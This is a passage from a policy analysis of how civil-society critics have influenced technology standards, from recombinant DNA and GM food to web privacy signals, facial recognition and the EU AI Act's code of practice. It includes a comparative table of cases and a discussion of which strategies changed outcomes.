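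Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that allow mass surveillance, but the Partnership on AI was unlikely to support one because its members sold these technologies. After resigning, Access Now campaigned for a ban with many other organisations. The AI Act of 2024 restricted the police's use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, and banned building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. The campaign deserves some credit for this, but the resignation probably made little difference, since the Partnership's rules would not have stopped a member from campaigning. The Partnership continued, and many non-profit groups stayed in it.

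### Disputes over the code of practice

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the AI Act uses a code of practice until standards exist. Independent academics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting, which began in the autumn of 2024. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in the process. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that only model providers could attend the workshops with the chairs, while everyone else had a supporting role.

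The press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting of the code in March 2025 because the third draft offered no concrete protection for people's access to reliable information. Organisations representing authors, performers and publishers declared that they could not support that draft's copyright provisions. The Commission still published the final version in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but none on reliable information.

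In the safety chapter, groups worried about catastrophic risks got firmer wording than groups worried about discrimination. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider dangers to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they have more freedom to decide whether these are serious enough to matter. The chairs' expertise may explain part of this difference, and the Act's definition of systemic risk also favoured very large-scale dangers.

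Meta also declined to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. Signing does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard.

A standard for general-purpose models could eventually provide that presumption, and critics have a chance to influence it before the drafting starts. The Commission's request for the standard will set the scope of the work, and the Act requires the Commission to consult an advisory forum before making the request. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European office as one of two co-chairs on 16 November 2026.

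### Seoul and the limits proposed by OpenAI

At a summit in December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, issued the Seoul Statement, promising to pay more attention to critics' concerns. They undertook to consider the social as well as the technical side of AI, to better understand how standards affect human rights, to include more kinds of participants, and to help more countries and organisations take part. These commitments are general, and the statement does not give civil society groups a vote or money for travel. Critics may find it most useful to quote when a committee rules that human rights are outside its scope, an argument IETF engineers often made.

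On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". The limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each one.

Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much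 of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by rewarding successful results, and can make it far more useful without making it better at predicting text.

These arguments are about definitions and test methods, which standards committees usually settle, but no standards body is in charge of them yet. The proposal is at the stage where outsiders can most easily change its scope, and two of the companies that any limit would bind are already debating how to measure it. Unlike the work of JTC 21, the rule would define when a developer has to stop, which matters to people who want a pause. They would still have to accept that, under OpenAI's plan, development can resume whenever the safeguards are good enough, and they would want to know who decides that.

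## What separates the cases where critics changed the outcome

The table below applies the four tests (text, use, law, and delay or restriction) to the past cases and rates how confident one can be that critics caused any change. A dash means the question does not apply, usually because critics were not dealing with a standard. The table omits the AI standards because most are unfinished.

| Case | Critics' strategy | Text changed? | Standard used? | Binding law changed? | Technology delayed or restricted? | Did critics cause it? |
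|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976–79 | Hearings, comments, lawsuits | Slightly; lay members joined the committee | Yes | No | No; limits fell in 1979 | Fairly likely for the seats |
| Cambridge DNA ordinance, 1977 | Local law | – | Patchily enforced | Yes | Some experiments | Likely, though disputed |
| Frost bacteria, 1983–87 | Lawsuit | – | – | Existing law enforced | About four years | In part |
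| Codex safety assessment, 2000–03 | Joined as observers | Slightly | Rarely as a legal defence | No clear effect | No | Doubtful |
| Codex labelling, to 2011 | Joined as observers | Barely | Little | No | No | Little to explain |
| GM food in Europe, 1996–2004 | Pressure on shops and governments | – | – | Yes | Yes | Likely, with others |
| Dutch GM debate, 2001–02 | Walkout | No | – | No | No | Nothing to explain |
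| Responsible soya, from mid-2000s | Some joined, others refused | Yes | Little | No | Hardly | Likely for the text |
| DuPont nano framework, 2005–07 | One group joined, twenty refused | Yes | Unclear | No | One pilot test | Very likely for the text |
| FDA nano petition, 2006–12 | Petition, lawsuit | – | – | No | No | Little to explain |
| Nanosilver, 2013 and 2017 | Lawsuits | – | – | Existing law enforced | Yes | Very likely |
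| French nanoparticle register, 2007–13 | Joined state-led talks | – | – | Yes | No, reporting only | Likely |
| IETF privacy guidance, 2010–13 | Joined | Yes | Unevenly | No | No | Very likely for the text |
| IETF human rights guidelines, 2014–24 | Joined | Yes, as research | Hardly | No | No | Very likely for the text |
| Free web certificates, from 2012 | Built their own service | Yes | Widely | No | – | Likely |
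| Do Not Track, 2011–19 | Joined; one advocate left | Yes | Hardly | No | No | Likely for the text |
| Global Privacy Control, from 2020 | Wrote a signal for an existing law | Yes | Widely, with gaps | Yes | Some data sales | Likely |
| Facial recognition code, 2014–16 | Walkout | No | Unclear | No | No | Nothing to explain |
| Illinois biometric law, from 2008 | Legislation, lawsuits | – | – | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
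| City facial recognition bans, from 2019 | Local law | – | – | Yes | Government use, with gaps | Likely |
| Copy protection in browsers, 2013–17 | Joined, then walkout | Slightly | Yes, by every major browser | No | No | Doubtful |

No walkout changed a text or a law by itself, and neither did the refusals over DuPont's framework and the soya label. Critics who joined mostly changed wording, which companies could then ignore. Most changes in law came from critics who went to voters, a legislature, a city council or a government. The French register is an exception, because critics won it in talks, though the state they were talking to had promised to legislate.

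### A lawsuit, a local law or a trade rule to fall back on

Critics bargain better when they can get something outside the standards process, and this explains more of the cases in the table than any other factor. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control come closest to a controlled comparison. Both are browser signals that went through the W3C, but Global Privacy Control had a law behind it and won wide support from websites, while Do Not Track had neither. The comparison is imperfect because Global Privacy Control was also simpler, and its designers had learned from Do Not Track's failure.

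The facial recognition talks are harder to explain. Illinois and Texas already required companies to get consent, so the advocates had an alternative, but it didn't change the trade associations' position at all. Illinois users had only just begun to sue, and companies had little reason to expect similar laws in the other 48 states. The Illinois law later made Facebook and Clearview change their practices without any agreement from their trade associations.

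Companies also have alternatives when talks break down, so critics' influence depends on whose alternative is better. Companies that lost the argument over decryption at the IETF went to ETSI, and film companies could have sent viewers to apps if the W3C had refused EME. EFF's fallback was weaker, since the constitutional challenge it began in 2016 eventually failed.

An outside rule can also help people who are already on the committee. ISO 26000 is ISO's guidance on social responsibility, a subject on which companies, unions and campaigners disagree a lot. *Developing the future ISO SR 26000 Standard* (2007), by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, describes labour as under-represented in the drafting. But *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development* (Balzarova and Castka, 2012) found that labour representatives used an agreement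 between ISO and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, to tie the text more closely to ILO documents.

Evidence from voluntary schemes supports the same conclusion. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 initiatives in which companies, civil society groups and others set standards together, including the soya round table and the Forest Stewardship Council. Drawing on a decade of research and hundreds of interviews, it concluded that such schemes cannot protect human rights without public regulation alongside them. They can achieve good results while companies want to change, but can do little once companies no longer want to.

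That verdict may be too sweeping. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* includes a reply arguing that four initiatives have highly developed accountability mechanisms and fill gaps that governments leave, though it concedes that all four have fallen well short of perfect consistency. MSI Integrity's argument rests largely on how the schemes are designed and run, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar industries that have no scheme. Still, the soya standard and Do Not Track both failed in the way MSI Integrity describes.

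### Whether anyone needs the critics' agreement

As far as the record shows, no standards body in the table gave critics anything substantial for fear of losing them. The cases therefore give little support to the idea that critics gain influence because a standards body wants to look balanced. NTIA's facial recognition talks fit that idea worst, because they were meant to include consumers yet produced a code after the consumer advocates had left.

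Cambridge fits best, although in that case a company, Biogen, needed the agreement of a city council. Biogen accepted conditions that no federal rule required, and the residents who feared its plant had influence because councillors needed their votes.

Seats on a governing body are a poor measure of this kind of power. In 40% of the initiatives surveyed in the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *The New Regulators* (2018), one group has at least twice as many seats on the main decision-making body as any other, and that group is sometimes civil society.

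Formal objections rarely prevented the Marine Stewardship Council from certifying a fishery as sustainable, though it ought to need its critics more than most standard-setters do, because its label would lose much of its value if conservation groups disowned it. Anyone who has taken part in an assessment can object to the result, and an independent adjudicator rules on the objection. Christian, Ainley and colleagues (2013), in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, counted 19 formal objections in about 15 years, only one of which prevented a certification. By then the scheme had certified more than 170 fisheries.

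The scheme's own later count sounds much better for critics. The Marine Stewardship Council's *The MSC objections procedure* reports objections in 46 completed assessments, four-fifths of which led to a change in the assessment. But only two fisheries failed to win certification as a result. The two counts are compatible, because objectors often obtained changed scores, extra conditions or better plans, such as gear that catches fewer seabirds, but almost never a refusal. Critics therefore have reason to use the procedure if they want a fishery to improve, but will nearly always be disappointed if they want it to lose the label.

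### Whether the technology has already arrived

EME fits this explanation best. Every major browser already supported it by the final vote, so neither EFF nor the W3C could withhold much. European supermarkets, by contrast, dropped GM ingredients within a few years of first selling them, when replacing them was still fairly cheap, but most companies that depended on GM animal feed kept using it.

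Facebook's photo tagging fits this pattern worst, because the company shut it down after the Illinois lawsuit, when it already covered more than a billion people. Wide adoption increased Facebook's potential damages, since every user in Illinois was a possible claimant. A popular product is hard to bargain over in a standards committee, but it can be a better target in court if a law already applies to it.

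Timing also matters within standards bodies. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli summarise their study of ISO, IEC and the body that writes international accounting rules, based on a survey of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews. They found that a country's influence depended less on its economic power than on whether its firms learned about new projects early and presented a common position. European institutions supported this better for product standards and American ones for accounting, which is why each side tended to prevail in its own field.

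Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms, so their results show how companies from one country beat those from another. A consumer group that learns about a project early may still lack the votes to change it. But ISO 26000 suggests that arriving late also puts advocates at a disadvantage. Between 2002 and 2004, before the drafting group existed, ISO found that the parties disagreed about certification (independent checks that an organisation complies) and dropped it. Consumer representatives kept asking for certification during the drafting, and the drafters mostly rejected their comments.

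### What the critics ask for

Narrow technical demands do better than demands that question the technology itself, at least inside committees, but this explanation doesn't fit every case. It fits the IETF, where participants accepted surveillance as a problem for protocol designers but mostly ignored advice on human rights in general, even though advocates had worked patiently on both. In the EME dispute, however, even a covenant limited to researchers looking for privacy and security flaws failed. European shoppers who refused GM food altogether made one of the broadest demands in the table and largely got it.

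How much a demand would cost companies probably matters more than how technical it is. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022) tested this on 7,945 public comments about eight standards, covering goods from farmed trout to jewellery. Two research assistants coded what each comment asked for and whether the next version of the standard contained a matching change, which it did for only 7.8% of the comments. Of the 845 comments that asked for weaker rules, 240 (28.4%) succeeded, compared with 42 of the 519 (8.1%) that asked for stricter ones.

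Who sent the comment mattered less. Companies and their associations supplied two-thirds of the comments from identifiable senders, but industry comments were less likely than others to succeed unless they asked for weaker rules. NGO comments had no statistically significant advantage or disadvantage. Only about 14% of NGO comments asked for stricter rules, while far more asked for clarification. NGOs may have spent much of their limited time clarifying the standards.

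One agricultural standard received 6,844 of the comments, 40% of all comments were anonymous, and a change that matches a comment may have had another cause. The data also exclude private lobbying and anything said before the first draft, so they are most informative about the late, public stage of standard-setting. Organizations that run voluntary labels have a particular reason to accept weaker rules, since they need companies to sign up. Companies have another reason to adopt a standard that helps them comply with a law, but they still want it to be cheap to follow.

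Critics who control a standard can demand more of firms. *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* compares two American forestry labels, one founded by environmental activists and their allies and the other by the industry's trade association. Both added more detailed requirements over time, but the activists' label added more, and its additions were more likely to impose costs on firms. This is good evidence that a rival standard can stay strict, but it doesn't show how many forest owners will accept the stricter label when they can choose the industry's.

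### Divided critics and the radical flank effect

Unity among critics does not by itself explain these outcomes. The European campaign against GM food is the strongest case for it, since consumer groups, environmental groups and some governments all pushed the same way. Cambridge is the main exception. Its critics got an ordinance even though they were only loosely in touch with one another and the mayor wanted a complete ban when the review board did not. The nine advocates in the facial recognition talks were united and got nothing from them.

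Division can even help, according to research on the radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group makes a moderate one easier to accept. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with a total of 2,772 participants. Participants first read about one campaign group, whose aims and methods the researchers varied separately. They then read about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone.

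Support for the moderate group was higher when the other group had used tactics such as blocking traffic or damaging property. It averaged 5.25 compared with 5.01 in the first experiment, and 73 compared with 69 on a different scale in the second. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The radical groups themselves lost support. Radical aims without radical tactics did not raise support for the moderates in either experiment.

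This last result matters most here, because nearly all the extreme groups in the table were extreme only in their aims. The ETC Group wanted a moratorium on nanomaterials, and the Free Software Foundation wanted the W3C to reject copy protection entirely, but they relied mainly on reports, petitions and peaceful protest. The French protesters who broke up public meetings on nanotechnology did use disruptive tactics, but Parliament had already committed to the register, so the disruption can't have helped the moderates much.

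Other studies disagree about whether the effect exists at all:

- *The Radical Flank* reports two experiments, with 485 and 455 participants. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first, while in the second it only lowered support for the radicals.
- *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no gain for a moderate group. Extreme tactics also reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax.
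- *They’re going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, found that moderates gained support by actively distancing themselves from the radicals.

Surveys and news coverage give some idea of what happens outside experiments. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review* (2026) cites British polls taken just before and after a wave of protests by the disruptive group Just Stop Oil in 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Fund finances climate campaigns, and a rise between two polls could have other causes, but the direction agrees with the experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

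*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) followed the German press for longer. It used a language model to classify attitudes in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments, and checked samples of the results against human judgements. After a month of heavier coverage of the radical group Last Generation, news articles and readers of left-leaning outlets were more favourable to the moderate Fridays for Future than the baseline predicted, while readers of right-leaning outlets were less favourable. Over longer periods the positive effect disappeared. A standard usually takes about three years to write, so sympathy gained this way would rarely last until the vote.

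All these studies measure public attitudes, and a company's negotiator may think differently. DuPont's managers had watched the GM dispute, and they began working with Environmental Defense after the ETC Group had called for a moratorium. They may well have preferred a moderate partner because the alternative looked worse. We would need records of DuPont's internal discussions from 2004 to know.

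### Money and staying power

The IETF's privacy guidance is the best evidence that patience can work, since CDT kept staff there for years before Alissa Cooper led the writing of it. The strongest counterexample is Codex, where consumer observers argued over GM labels for nearly twenty years and got almost nothing. Some of the largest gains also came from groups that spent little time in committees, such as the ACLU's Illinois branch.

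Groups with more money can submit more comments. Balzarova and Castka tracked 2,052 comments on one draft of ISO 26000 to see which changed the next draft. The drafters accepted 186 of industry's 683 comments, 74 of the consumer representatives' 250, 65 of the NGOs' 264 and 25 of labour's 89. Each group's acceptance rate was between about 25% and 30%, so industry had the most influence because it commented most.

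Together, the consumer, NGO and labour groups submitted 603 comments and had 164 accepted, the same success rate as industry's and nearly the same number. A few joint comments appear more than once in these totals. Three poorly funded groups that shared the work could therefore nearly match industry in a committee open to them. But the count gives the same weight to a spelling correction as to a fundamental change, and it covers a guidance document that nobody can certify a company against, so companies had less to lose by giving way.

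Participation at the IETF is also uneven. *Leaders and participation* finds that private organisations from the United States dominate it and that the countries holding leadership roles change slowly. The paper treats the link between who takes part and what the IETF decides as an open question. Companies probably benefit from attending, since they have paid engineers to do so for decades, but nobody seems to have measured how much influence an additional advocate adds.

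### How far to trust the comparison

Twenty-one cases are too few to separate six explanations that often occur together. Illinois had a binding law, a right to sue and a fairly narrow demand, and any of these could explain the outcome. The cases also influenced one another, since EFF, CDT and the ACLU appear in several of them and the advocates behind Global Privacy Control had learned from Do Not Track. Comparing close pairs, such as those two signals or the two Codex negotiations, gives better evidence than counting the cases that fit each explanation.

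The cases in the table are there partly because they are well documented. Courts publish judgments, and the W3C and the IETF keep most of their arguments online, but ISO and CEN keep working drafts private. If a consumer expert quietly fixed a dangerous test method in a closed working group, that case would not appear in the table. This probably makes joining look less useful than it is, and van der Ven's study has the same limitation.

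Groups also choose the strategy they expect to work. Lawyers prefer cases they can win, while groups that refuse to join a committee often want something no committee would grant. Groups tend to walk out when they are already losing, so it isn't surprising that little changed after they left. EFF would probably have lost the vote on EME whether it resigned or not. Simpson and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in their own field, where groups may turn to radical tactics because moderates are gaining support. They quote Chenoweth and Schock, two scholars of protest movements, who warn that this research "tends to reflect biases of case selection and context".

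Outside pressure often fails too. Congress passed none of the dozen bills on recombinant DNA, the plaintiff in *Mack v. Califano* lost, and the petition to the FDA had produced little after six years. Other failures are easy to overlook because historians never wrote about many of the petitions and bills. A fair comparison would include every attempt to pass a law or win a lawsuit, and the advantage of outside pressure would look smaller.

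Participants who won, or thought they had, wrote many of the accounts. Consumers International announced a victory after both Codex negotiations, though it had won little in the second. Admissions against a writer's interest, such as Fredrickson's or Cath's, deserve more weight.

Successful refusals may leave almost no record. If several groups privately decline to join a company's scheme and the company drops it, there is no text to study and nobody has a reason to publicise the episode. This could easily happen with voluntary partnerships, which need respectable partners to start. It is less likely at ISO, where a project can begin once enough national bodies approve it and promise experts, most of whom work for companies.
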